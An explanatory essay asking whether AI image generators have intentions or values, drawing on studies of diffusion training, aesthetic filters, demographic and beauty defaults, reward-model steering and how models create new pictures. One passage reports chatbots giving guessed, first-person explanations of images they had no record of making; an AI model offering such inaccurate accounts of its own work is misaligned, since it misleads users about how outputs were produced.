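# Whether AI image generators have intentions or values of their own

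## What image generators are, and what it would mean for one to want something

An image generator is a computer system that produces pictures, usually from a written request called a prompt. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion made the technology widely known in 2022, and people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A prompt of a few words leaves most of a picture's details open, so the system has to fill them in, such as how old the person is, where the light comes from, and whether the room looks cheerful. The details it tends to produce when the user hasn't specified them are its defaults. These defaults follow patterns, and occasionally a system follows the pattern even when the user plainly asked for something else. This raises the question of whether an image generator has intentions or values of its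 own, or whether "wanting" is only a loose word for something else.

An image generator may return an attractive face when a user asks for an unattractive one. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports this result for two openly available models. Both drew an unattractive face on their own, but drew an attractive one when steered by a reward model, which is trained on human choices between pictures to predict which picture people will prefer. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked for pictures with deliberate faults such as poor lighting, smudged detail or a bleak mood, and models with extra training towards general taste often returned something conventionally pretty. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, gave 27 generators prompts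 that never mentioned appearance. Human raters compared faces from 23 of them with photographs of real people, and found the generated faces more attractive on average for all 23.

Yet many generators do draw ugliness on request. For *Draw an Ugly Person* (2025), Kwon, Yun and colleagues collected 624 pictures in April 2025 from ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini, using words such as "cruel" and "grotesque" along with their opposites. The products drew unpleasant people, disproportionately old white men. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), 60 people judged 1,200 generated images, and pictures of women made from negative prompts matched their prompts best, which the researchers had not expected. Guo and colleagues themselves found that models without the extra training coped reasonably well, and that Google's Nano Banana did best on most of their measures. So only some image generators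 override the request, and one can compare them with those that follow it to look for the part that differs.

The user did not want the handsome face. The preference for it may have come from the people who once clicked on the prettier of two pictures, the engineers who decided to train on those clicks, the photographers who posted flattering portraits, or the software itself. Asking the software does not settle the question. When Kwon and colleagues had three of the chatbots explain their pictures, the answers often cited the training data, or a separate image model whose workings the chatbot had no access to. The researchers interpreted this as avoidance of accountability. A more mundane interpretation is that where a separate model draws the picture, the chatbot has no record of how it was made, so any first-person explanation it gives is a guess.

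### From prompt to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise from random static in many small steps, which it learns to do from captioned images. *How to Read a Generative AI Image System* (Salvaggio, 2023) describes LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images, as a list of about five billion web addresses of images, each paired with text that appeared near the image, such as a caption or the description that websites supply for blind readers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists publicly available internet data and data from partner companies among the sources for a much newer model.

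In training, a program takes one of these pictures and adds static, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely. It passes the result to the denoiser, the system's main network, which estimates the clean picture. Early estimates are very poor. The program measures how far each one is from the original and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this with other pictures a vast number of times, without engineers writing any rules about things like noses or shadows.

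A text encoder, usually a network trained separately, turns the caption into lists of numbers that are similar for related phrases. The denoiser receives these numbers along with the noisy picture. A blurry picture captioned "dog" is more likely to show ears and fur than a windscreen, so the denoiser makes smaller errors when it uses the caption, and training pushes it to do so.

When a user sends a prompt, the same machinery runs without an original picture. Salvaggio calls the prompt "a caption for an image that doesn't exist yet", which is about right. The program fills a frame with random static, the text encoder converts the prompt, and the denoiser estimates a clean picture as if the static were hiding one. The program moves the frame part of the way towards that estimate and returns it to the denoiser for another round. Mannering and colleagues used fifty rounds in one of their experiments;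 some fast models need only one. Broad layout tends to settle early and fine texture late. Many systems work on a compressed version of the picture, which a final network expands to full size. Starting from different static produces a different picture, even with the same prompt.

Two features of this procedure bear on whether an image generator can want something. The model's weights don't change while it generates an image, so a diffusion model on its own retains nothing from one request to the next. The procedure also has no step that compares the finished image with the request and starts again if they don't match.

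Products can add such parts. A company's software may rewrite a prompt or refuse it before drawing starts. In some products a general language model, the kind of network that writes a chatbot's replies, produces the picture itself; others plan in text and then draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can reason about a request, search the web and make several images from one prompt. Separate safety models check the prompt beforehand and the picture afterwards, and can block either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons before it generates. In Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026, developers can choose how much the model plans a scene before drawing it, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). A plan in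 words differs from a frame of static because it can describe a picture that does not exist yet, and the drawing can then match that description or fail to match it.

### Tendency, objective, goal, value

"The generator wanted a handsome face" can mean at least four things. People don't distinguish between them in ordinary speech, and researchers often don't either, so the terms need to be defined.

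A statistical tendency is a regularity in what a system produces. A loaded die lands on six more often than a fair one because it is weighted with lead. Nothing in the die represents that outcome. If a finger blocks its roll, the die will settle on another face and do nothing further to reach six.

A training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a model to improve, and engineers set it. In plain diffusion training, the objective is to reduce the difference between the denoiser's estimate and the real picture, with no measure of beauty. Preference tuning trains an image model further to produce pictures that a reward model or human raters score highly, and its objective is that score. An objective is like a thermostat's setting, which a householder chooses for reasons the thermostat doesn't share, perhaps to save on gas. But the comparison overstates the objective's role in the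 finished image model, because a thermostat uses its setting all day, while a training objective is used during training and is usually absent from the system that later generates pictures. The finished model need not represent the objective, let alone pursue it.

A goal is an outcome that a system represents and adjusts its behaviour to bring about. A chess program, for example, holds a description of the board, searches through moves and replies, and picks a sequence that leads towards checkmate. If the opponent blocks that sequence, the program finds another. An intent is a goal that guides one act, such as making a picture.

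A value is a lasting standard that a system uses to rank outcomes and that guides its actions across situations. An honest person, for example, tells the truth to both the tax office and friends, even when they would gain by lying. The chess program also ranks outcomes, but its ranking applies only to one game. Standards vary in how broadly they apply, and there is probably no sharp line at which one becomes a value.

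The handsome face alone fits every one of these descriptions. It could come from a skewed set of training portraits or from tuning on a reward model's score. It could also come from an internal representation of an attractive face that corrects the image whenever it deviates, and that representation could be part of a broader standard that also applies to kitchens and landscapes. Distinguishing these explanations takes more than a collection of outputs. It requires experiments such as changing the training data, removing the tuning, disturbing the image halfway through generation, and trying prompts where good looks conflict with the user's request.

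Agency is the capacity to act for goals of one's own, but accounts differ on what this requires. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) describe a demanding notion called intentional agency, which means acting in accordance with goals that one consciously represents and desires. They hold that generative AI lacks it. In the same paper, they use "agent" on its own for any goal-directed system, as several other philosophers do. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a generator and still disagree about whether it is an agent. It is also unclear what makes a goal one's own. A thermostat's target of 20 degrees plainly belongs to the householder who set it, but a value can come from other people and still be one's own, as when someone learns honesty from parents and teachers.

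### Three answers

Many critics and philosophers hold that the outputs reflect only data and selection. Salvaggio comes close to this view when he treats a generated image as a picture of how the training set sorts images under words. Guo and colleagues attribute the prettifying to a human decision. They argue that the models are doing what their training objectives reward, not malfunctioning, and that the values involved may be the developers' own. The philosophical support for this view rests on the demanding notion of agency. Pearson and colleagues quote Salles and others, who wrote in 2020 that explaining an intentional action means citing beliefs and desires, and that nobody could plausibly ascribe these to the AI of the day. This view is simple, and it identifies everyone who contributed to the handsome face. But showing that a disposition came from raters' clicks does not yet show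 what kind of disposition the model now has, and a remark from 2020 cannot settle the question for products that draft a plan before they draw.

Other writers allow the systems some agency, usually a modest sort without consciousness. They usually identify it by a degree of self-regulation within the limits of a design, and by behaviour that designers and users do not fully foresee. Arielli's *On Vector Agency* sets out this view and observes that image models reinterpret prompts in ways that can look like goal-seeking, though it puts "goals" in quotation marks and regards them as products of training. Pearson and colleagues add that the outputs depart from what programmers and prompters intended but are not accidents, since they fit the prompt. This view suits the puzzle rather well, since quite possibly no rater, engineer or user ever meant to rule out plain faces, and yet something in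 the system now works against them. But unforeseen behaviour is weak evidence of agency, because dice are unpredictable too. Even minimal agency requires a system to represent an outcome and make some correction towards it, and whether a denoiser does either is an empirical question.

The remaining answer, and Arielli's main argument, is that agency belongs to the system of people and machines. He borrows an example from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who held that the whole cockpit of pilots, instruments, checklists and maps flies an airliner. In image-making, Arielli attributes agency to users, models, data and interfaces together. He calls this "vector agency" because each part pushes the result in some direction and with some strength. In his view, a tool is "fossilised" agency because it preserves its makers' purposes, and a trained network holds such traces from countless people,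 which become active again when the model runs. Arielli acknowledges that if everything that makes a difference counts as an agent, the word stops distinguishing anything. His account does suggest a way to test how much a part contributes, which is to remove it and see how much the result changes. Mannering and colleagues did more or less that when they ran the same models with and without the reward model.

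### Four candidates

The term "image generator" is also too vague to identify what might want something. It could refer to at least four things, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for the others.

The bare model is the denoiser with its text encoder, just after training on captioned pictures. It is the simplest candidate and the closest to the loaded die, but unlike a die, it repeatedly corrects a half-made picture.

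The tuned model is much the same network as the bare model, but preference tuning has adjusted its weights to favour pictures people like. If any part of the system has a taste, the tuned model is the natural place to look for it. It is also probably the version most users meet. Mannering and colleagues report that most models on the open-weight leaderboard of LMArena, a site that ranks generators by visitors' votes between pairs of pictures, have had some preference tuning.

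The planning product combines a model with a written plan, web search, the company's instructions and checks on the result. It is the strongest candidate for having a represented goal, since the plan may state one in plain language. But it is also shaped by the purposes of the most people, which makes it harder to establish that any goal is the product's own.

The loop formed by a model and its users extends furthest. People curate generated pictures, keeping some and discarding others, and post their favourites online, where developers may collect them to train later models. Salvaggio calls this a self-sustaining feedback loop. It can drift towards one kind of picture without anyone in it choosing that direction, and its boundary is hard to define because it includes the users, the websites that carry their pictures and models that do not exist yet.

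## What human-made training images leave in a model

The bare model learns from captioned pictures, so its defaults may come from the people who made, described and collected those pictures. A photograph reaches a training set only if someone thought the scene worth photographing and the result worth posting. Families post birthdays but not arguments, and estate agents tidy a kitchen before they photograph it, so the typical kitchen in a posted photograph is cleaner than the typical kitchen in a home.

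Captions reflect what people think needs mentioning. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, searched the captions used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion for 62 occupations. Gender was stated in 68% of captions for pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A model trained on such captions can learn to associate the word "mechanic" on its own with men, although no caption writer intended this.

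The non-profit LAION built its LAION-5B dataset from pairs of image addresses and descriptions on web pages archived by Common Crawl, another non-profit. This method favours people who post a lot on public pages and write descriptions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured who appears in an earlier LAION set of 400 million pairs. Their software found almost 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify, and labelled 42% of them as men and 35% as women. It found no clear sign of race or ethnicity for more than half, and labelled about 28% as white, roughly four times the share of the next largest racial or ethnic group.

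In the same study, men appeared with captions containing crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the set would predict, and people labelled Middle Eastern about three times as often. The labels describe only perceived appearance, and even two human annotators agreed only moderately on race. Still, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. News editors and caption writers had linked certain faces with crime before any model was trained on the pictures.

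### The aesthetic filter

Images scraped from the web include many blurry product shots and broken banners, so developers usually filter them. One of the most influential filters is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" A network called CLIP first converts the image into a long list of numbers that describe its content. The predictor then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores come close to people's actual ratings.

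Whoever builds a dataset then picks a threshold and drops every picture that scores below it. LAION started with 2.37 billion pictures with English captions (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). A threshold of 4.5 left 1.2 billion, and a threshold of 5 left 600 million, which became the training set for the first Stable Diffusion. Only 12 million pictures scored 6 or more, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or more, about one in 3,800 of the original pictures. At thresholds that high, a kind of picture that scores slightly lower on average can disappear almost entirely, even if most people would hardly notice the difference in quality.

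Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that the ratings came from rather few people. About 60% of the rated pictures were photographs from an English-language contest website, whose members voted on them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated images that 294 AI enthusiasts rated, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of those ratings. The rest were logos, which 18 volunteers rated. LAION contributors Thoukydidis and hlky call these datasets limited in *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*.

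Schuhmann also made the final design choices by eye. He reports that more complex versions of the predictor matched the human ratings slightly better, but that the simple one ranked pictures in a way that looked best "in our subjective view". The filter therefore partly reflects his own taste rather than a faithful average of its raters' preferences.

Contest members had voted on how well a photograph suited a theme, and themes with a negative mood, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. Merging the ratings also removed the themes, so the predictor learned from the scores without them. It may therefore give a good frightening picture a lower score partly because voters had scored frightening themes lower. Averaging also hid disagreement, which in the contest data was greatest over unconventional photographs.

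Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on about 330,000 artworks. Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Egyptian or Islamic collections. In a second set, mostly of modern Western art, 208 of 214 pictures by the French street-scene painter Édouard Cortès scored that high, but only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings did. In LAION's own data, captions mentioning women were more common above 6.5 than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common.

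The researchers describe this as an imperial, realist and male gaze. The evidence is strongest for realism. They acknowledge that the museum result partly reflects medium, since many of the low-scoring collections consist of photographed objects. European sculpture and decorative arts also did badly, with one picture in 37,709 passing, and no pictures of Greek and Roman art passed. The 6.5 threshold is far stricter than the threshold of 5 used for the first Stable Diffusion, although developers often use the stricter set for later fine-tuning. The audit shows whose taste the filter encodes, but it didn't compare models trained with and without the filter, so the effect on a finished model remains a likely inference.

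### Defaults in current models

This kind of tracing is much harder for newer models. Taylor and colleagues note that the description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a 2024 model, mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", so researchers studying its defaults have to start from the pictures it produces.

For *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) wrote 140 prompts, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person", based on a standard psychological list of human values. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image each generated 50 pictures per prompt, 28,000 in all. Software described the pictures and grouped similar scenes. For success, 62.8% of the pictures showed a man in a suit at an office desk. For pleasure, the most common scene was a woman in swimwear on a beach.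 Men dominated the pictures for positive values (60.6%) and even more so those for negative values (84.8%), so the pictures don't simply flatter men. Children almost never appeared as the successful or free person.

The study also measured how varied the scenes were. If *p* is the share of pictures showing a given scene, the effective number of scenes is one divided by the sum of *p*² over all scenes. Fifty pictures of the same scene give 1, and fifty spread evenly over five scenes give 5. The models averaged about 3.5. People in an earlier cross-cultural study, who listed situations in which each value matters, reached 15.2. They connected success with sports training and exams as well as careers. The models' scenes were therefore less varied than the situations people listed, but this doesn't show that they were less varied than the training data, since people may well think of exams and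 still post portraits taken in offices to illustrate success.

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* studied appearance directly. The researchers wrote 1,496 prompts describing men, women and non-binary people with traits that a language model had sorted as positive, negative or neutral. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model from the image company Freepik, each generated two pictures of every person, one from the short prompt and one from a longer description written by a language model, for a total of 5,984 pictures. Sixty women and non-binary social media users in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three people rating each one.

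The raters placed 86.5% of the people in the three lightest of six skin types and judged 74% to be between 18 and 34. They put 22% of the pictures on the "not safe for work" half of the scale, although Freepik had trained F-Lite only on images marked as safe. Prompts with negative traits produced more sexualised pictures than neutral prompts about women. Raters agreed well on skin tone and age but much less on whether a picture looked exaggeratedly ugly or as if it had a beauty filter.

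The prompts included traits such as blue eyes, which probably raised the share of light skin in the skin-tone figure. The evidence for the erasure in the title was mixed. The models did seem to override some requested features, for example by producing fuller lips when the prompt specified a woman with narrow ones, but the ratings didn't support a general rule. The study is good evidence that models default to young, light-skinned people, and weaker evidence that they leave out features people call ugly even when prompted for them.

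### Reflection and amplification

A model may reflect such skews in its data or amplify them. It reflects a skew when a feature is about as common in its output as in the training pictures, and amplifies it when the output leans further in the same direction. Which of these one finds depends on which training pictures one counts.

Suppose that 1,000 training captions mention a baker and that 300 of the pictures show women. These numbers are invented. A model gets the prompt "a baker" a hundred times and draws 15 women. That looks like clear amplification, since women drop from 30% to 15%. But now split the captions by whether they state the baker's gender:

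| Invented training captions | Pictures | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the gender | 400 | 210 | 52.5% |
| Don't state it | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Seshadri and colleagues measure amplification as how far the output is from an even split minus how far the training data is. Measured against all captions, amplification is 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points. The prompt "a baker" resembles the captions in the second row, which don't state a gender. Measured against those, amplification is 35 − 35 = 0, so the model matches its data exactly.

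Their real results followed a similar pattern. When the researchers included all training captions for an occupation, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify gender skews by 12.57 points on average. Leaving out captions that stated a gender reduced this to 8.66 points, and also choosing the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 4.35. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, the amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure slightly understates the amplification because many captions state the gender. For captions that didn't, it was 2.05 points.

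So most of the apparent amplification in that old model came from comparing short prompts with detailed captions. This doesn't help users much, because they do type short prompts. In the invented example, they would get 15% women from a collection that has 30%. The caption writers' habit of mentioning only the unusual case is enough to produce that difference.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. For each of many words for people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in pictures generated by two early Stable Diffusion models. A straight line through the data accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. This is strong evidence that the models' gender defaults track their training data, but it doesn't show much about amplification, because a model that doubled every skew would fit a straight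 line just as well. The rest of the variation could come from indirect associations between words, the training process, or real amplification.

### Testing "it only reflects its data"

A correlation can't show that the pictures caused the default. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice and change only the pictures. Among those whose captions mention success, one could swap half of the office scenes for farms, kitchens and football pitches, keeping the number of pictures and the random starting weights the same. Repeating this with different shares of office scenes would make the result more convincing. If the man at the desk became rarer in the output as his share of the training pictures fell, that would be evidence that the pictures caused the default. If he appeared just as often, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the text encoder, which is usually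 trained on a separate collection.

Training a large model twice is expensive. A cheaper option is to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on a new set of pictures, and compare it with a copy given the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures. This can show that new pictures can shift a default, but not where the old default came from. Girrbach and colleagues leave tests on rebalanced data to future work.

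One recent experiment changed a single part of the system and found a source of cultural bias outside the training images. Several commercial image generators rewrite a user's prompt before producing the image, usually without showing the user the new version. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They requested each of 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", once with no country named and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place. The rewritten prompts for the United States stayed closest to the version with no country. For non-Western places, the software repeatedly added the same small set of stereotyped words, whatever the topic.

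The researchers then gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open models that don't rewrite prompts. Within each model, only the wording changed, so the added stereotypes in the pictures came from the rewriting. This part of the study covered only English prompts about four countries, but it is enough to refute the claim that every cultural default comes from an image model's training pictures.

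The rewriting software learned its stereotypes from text, which is also data, but counting that text broadens the claim that a model's defaults reflect its data. If "data" includes every picture, sentence, rating and instruction that people ever put into a product, it's hard to imagine a default that wouldn't reflect it. The narrower claim about training pictures is more useful because it could be shown to be false. Guo and colleagues suggest that demographic skews come mainly from the original training pictures and aesthetic ones from later tuning on human preferences. The LAION filter complicates this division because it selected for a particular taste before any such tuning began.

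### Whether inherited values can be one's own

Suppose every default in an image generator traces back to people. Many critics conclude that the model has no values of its own. They reason that all its standards came from others, and that a standard that came from others isn't one's own.

The second premise fails for human beings. A woman who grew up with pictures of tidy kitchens and realist landscapes may still love both at fifty, and nobody would say the taste belongs to her parents. Like a model, she didn't choose the first pictures she saw. People get their language, manners and most of their moral convictions in much the same way, so if inheritance ruled out ownership, nobody would own any values.

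This reply removes an objection, but it doesn't show that an image generator has values. To show that, the inherited default would have to be a value and not just a statistical tendency. The gender defaults seem to be weak evidence of a value. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted with training captions that stated a gender, the picture matched it in more than 98% of cases. A skew that one word can override behaves like a guess about missing information, whereas a person who valued having men in certain jobs would be harder to dissuade. The attractive face that appears against the user's request is a better candidate for a value, but in the models that Mannering and colleagues compared, it appeared only with steering by a reward model.

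Owning a taste may also require some ability to question or change it. A person brought up with narrow tastes can notice where they came from, visit a gallery of abstract art and change her mind. An image model on its own can't look for the pictures that were filtered out of its training data, and its weights don't change while it generates an image. Engineers decide whether it is ever trained on different pictures. On a demanding view of ownership, this is the real difference between the model and the person.

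That requirement may be too strict. Small children have preferences they have never examined, and most adults have never examined most of theirs. A weaker requirement is that the system itself uses the standard, so that it notices when a result departs from it and corrects the result. A denoiser does correct a half-made picture at every step, but whether it corrects towards anything that deserves to be called a standard depends on how the network works, which we can't learn from a list of its training pictures.

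## How a model makes pictures it was never shown

Most generated pictures match nothing in the training set, and people often take novelty as a sign of will. Whether this novelty points to intent depends on where it comes from. For small diffusion models, researchers can now explain it in enough detail to predict individual pictures. Their explanation starts from the odd fact that a model that did its training task perfectly would never produce a new picture.

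### The training task and its perfect solution

Treat a picture as a long list of numbers, *x*, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. In training, a program draws a second list of the same length, ε, from a bell curve centred on zero. It multiplies this noise by the noise level σ and adds it to the picture:

*y* = *x* + σε

The denoiser receives the noisy picture *y* and the noise level σ, and returns an estimate of the noise, ε̂(*y*, σ). Training adjusts the network's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

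*L* = average of ‖ε − ε̂(*y*, σ)‖²

The bars and the square mean that the program subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the results. The average runs over the training pictures, the random draws of noise and the noise levels. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean picture, since subtracting σε̂ from *y* leaves an estimate of *x*. Many systems also shrink the picture's numbers as they add noise, which changes the formulas but not the argument.

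Suppose the training set has *n* pictures, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the denoiser can compute any function. A given *y* could have been made from any of these pictures, so let *w*ᵢ be the probability that it was made from *x*ᵢ. The expected squared error of an estimate *c* is then the sum of *w*ᵢ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*‖² over all the pictures. Setting its derivative to zero gives *c* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the best estimate is a weighted average of the training pictures.

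Bayes' rule supplies the weights. Each training picture is equally likely to begin with, so *w*ᵢ depends only on how probable the noise is that would turn *x*ᵢ into *y*. For bell-curve noise, that gives

*w*ᵢ ∝ exp(−‖*y* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. Training pictures close to the noisy one count for a lot, and distant ones for almost nothing.

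The smallest useful example has two training pictures of one pixel each, −1 for black and +1 for white. Let σ be 1 and the noisy value be 0.5. The distances to the two pictures are 1.5 and 0.5, so half their squares are 1.125 and 0.125. Since exp(−1.125) is about 0.32 and exp(−0.125) about 0.88, the weights come to roughly 0.27 for black and 0.73 for white. The estimate is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, a light grey that neither training picture contains. With the noisy value held at 0.5, the blend disappears as the noise shrinks:

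| Noise level σ | Weight of −1 | Weight of +1 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | less than 0.001 | more than 0.999 | 1.00 |

Generation finishes at noise levels near zero, where the estimate is practically a single training picture. The frame also moves towards the estimate along the way. As it gets closer to one training picture, that picture receives more weight and pulls the frame harder, which Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe as positive feedback in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. This happens whether the frame has one pixel or a million. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*, the physicist Giulio Biroli says of diffusion models, "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize."

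A model therefore makes new pictures because it falls short of its training objective, as measured on the training set. A denoiser that was perfect for every photograph anyone might take, not just those in the training set, would also produce new photographs. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues argue in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that training normally reaches a smooth approximation of this broader denoiser well before it reaches the one that copies training images.

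### Pictures assembled from patches

Kamb and Ganguli analyzed two limits of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a window around it, a property called locality. The network also uses the same filters everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance. They then derived, without training anything, the best denoiser that obeys both limits.

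The result looks like the ideal denoiser, except that it compares patches instead of whole pictures. For each pixel, the equations measure how far the surrounding patch is from every patch in the training set, then use those distances to weight an average of the patches' central pixels. Equivariance alone would only allow shifted copies of training pictures. Adding locality lets opposite corners of the frame move towards patches from different photographs, and a patch can end up anywhere in the frame. Kamb and Ganguli call the resulting picture a patch mosaic.

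The paper's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can return only those two. A denoiser that uses only a three-by-three-pixel window around each pixel can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own window. This allows stripes two pixels wide but not one pixel wide. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the size of the frame, even though the training set contains no stripes, blobs or edges.

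To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting static to their equations and to trained networks, then compared the resulting tiny pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They measured agreement with *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when the prediction explains none of the variation between pixels. The median ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and the kind of picture. In the abstract, they report 0.94 to 0.96, the range for the best network on each dataset. Quanta Magazine reported the same result more loosely as an "average accuracy of 90%."

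The researchers fitted one setting to the trained networks, the size of the window at each stage of generation. The window shrinks from much of the picture at the start to less than about five pixels near the end. For one of the two networks trained on faces, the theory also worked better without equivariance, possibly because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the photographs. These adjustments are small compared with what the equations predict, which is the content of individual pictures that are not in the training data.

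The equations even reproduce the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Near the end of generation, parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop without any information about each other, so nothing ensures that trousers get two legs. Kamb told Quanta Magazine that the extra fingers in early AI pictures had reminded him of embryos, whose cells respond to their neighbours without a plan of the whole body and sometimes produce an extra finger.

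The theory is much less accurate for networks with attention, a component that lets any part of the picture influence any other. On 100 pictures from such a network, the median *r*² fell to 0.77, still above the ideal denoiser's 0.48. In the most common type of case, the network produced a recognisable object where the equations gave a similar but less coherent arrangement of patches. The equations also don't account for text prompts. Modern image generators use both attention and text, so the precise predictions apply to much simpler systems than the ones most people use. Biroli called the work "a very important part of the story" but "not the whole story".

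### Later work on locality and attention

Later research has disputed where locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the training photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a nearby pixel is usually a better guide to a hidden one than a distant pixel is. They found that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional design, shows much the same locality as deep networks, and that the pattern changes drastically on specialised collections of pictures. Their equations matched a deep model's estimates better than earlier hand-designed equations did. This fits with the diffusion transformer, a widely used newer design. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), it has no explicit spatial bias and learns all spatial structure from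 data.

The training photographs can't fully explain the new pictures either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of one network on the same 1,000 celebrity portraits and had each generate pictures from the same static. They varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network so that later filters cover more of it. With three pooling layers, the network produced fairly realistic new faces. With four it mostly returned training portraits, and with two it produced badly distorted heads. Keeping three layers but reducing the network's capacity gave blurred faces, even though the filters still covered as much of the picture as before.

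Only the design changed in this experiment, so it is good evidence that architecture matters, and that window size isn't the only feature that does. It is weaker evidence of how much these choices matter at commercial scale, because a thousand portraits is a very small training set. The experiment also bears on whose purpose shapes the pictures. An engineer who settles on three pooling layers hasn't chosen any particular face, but the design can determine whether the program copies its training images or produces new ones.

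In *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) studied what attention adds to a convolutional network. They made 2,048 tiny pictures, each with four blocks of colour pairs. If red went with green in one block of a picture, it went with green in all four, but the pairing differed between pictures. A plain convolutional network kept the pairing consistent in 10.88% of the pictures it generated, not far above the 5.38% expected from shuffling colour pairs at random. Adding one attention layer raised this to 64.03%. Their equations suggest that this is because attention draws each patch towards similar patches in the training set and also towards related patches in the picture being generated.

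That is a toy result, and attention across the whole picture may not always be necessary. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still made coherent, high-quality pictures when its attention layers were limited to a window of 13 by 13 positions. However, Stable Diffusion works partly on much smaller versions of the picture, where a window of that size covers much of the scene.

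Kang, Chen and Cheng studied larger diffusion transformers in *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026). In their account, attention gathers the parts of the noisy picture that help with a given patch, and another component uses that summary to estimate the clean patch. They tested this by restricting a model to a few selected patches and measuring how much worse its estimates became. When little noise remained, patches selected by attention, which vary with the picture's content, worked better than a fixed neighbourhood. Under heavy noise, choosing patches by distance worked about as well or better. A selection made by one model also helped another model trained on the same pictures, which suggests that much of what the models learn about context comes from those pictures.

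Kang and colleagues also point out that a trained transformer has no access to its training images when it generates a picture. The program uses regularities that training left in the network's weights, so the word "mosaic" can mislead by suggesting that it cuts pieces out of stored photographs. For small convolutional networks, the output is close to what a patch-matching procedure would produce.

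### When models copy

Image generators do sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data. Carlini and colleagues brought this to wide attention in 2023 with *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Bonnaire and colleagues say that systems such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E can reproduce a non-negligible share of their training data. More recent work has focused on the conditions under which this happens.

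Whether a model makes new pictures or copies its training set depends partly on how long it trains relative to the size of that set. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits. The networks began producing good new faces after about 100,000 updates to the weights, regardless of the number of portraits. They began copying after roughly 300 updates per portrait, or about 300,000 for 1,024 portraits. With 32,768 portraits, the network's errors on new faces were still close to its errors on training faces after 11 million updates. Larger sets still delayed copying when every update used the whole set, so the delay doesn't simply reflect how often the network is trained on each portrait. Larger networks started copying sooner.

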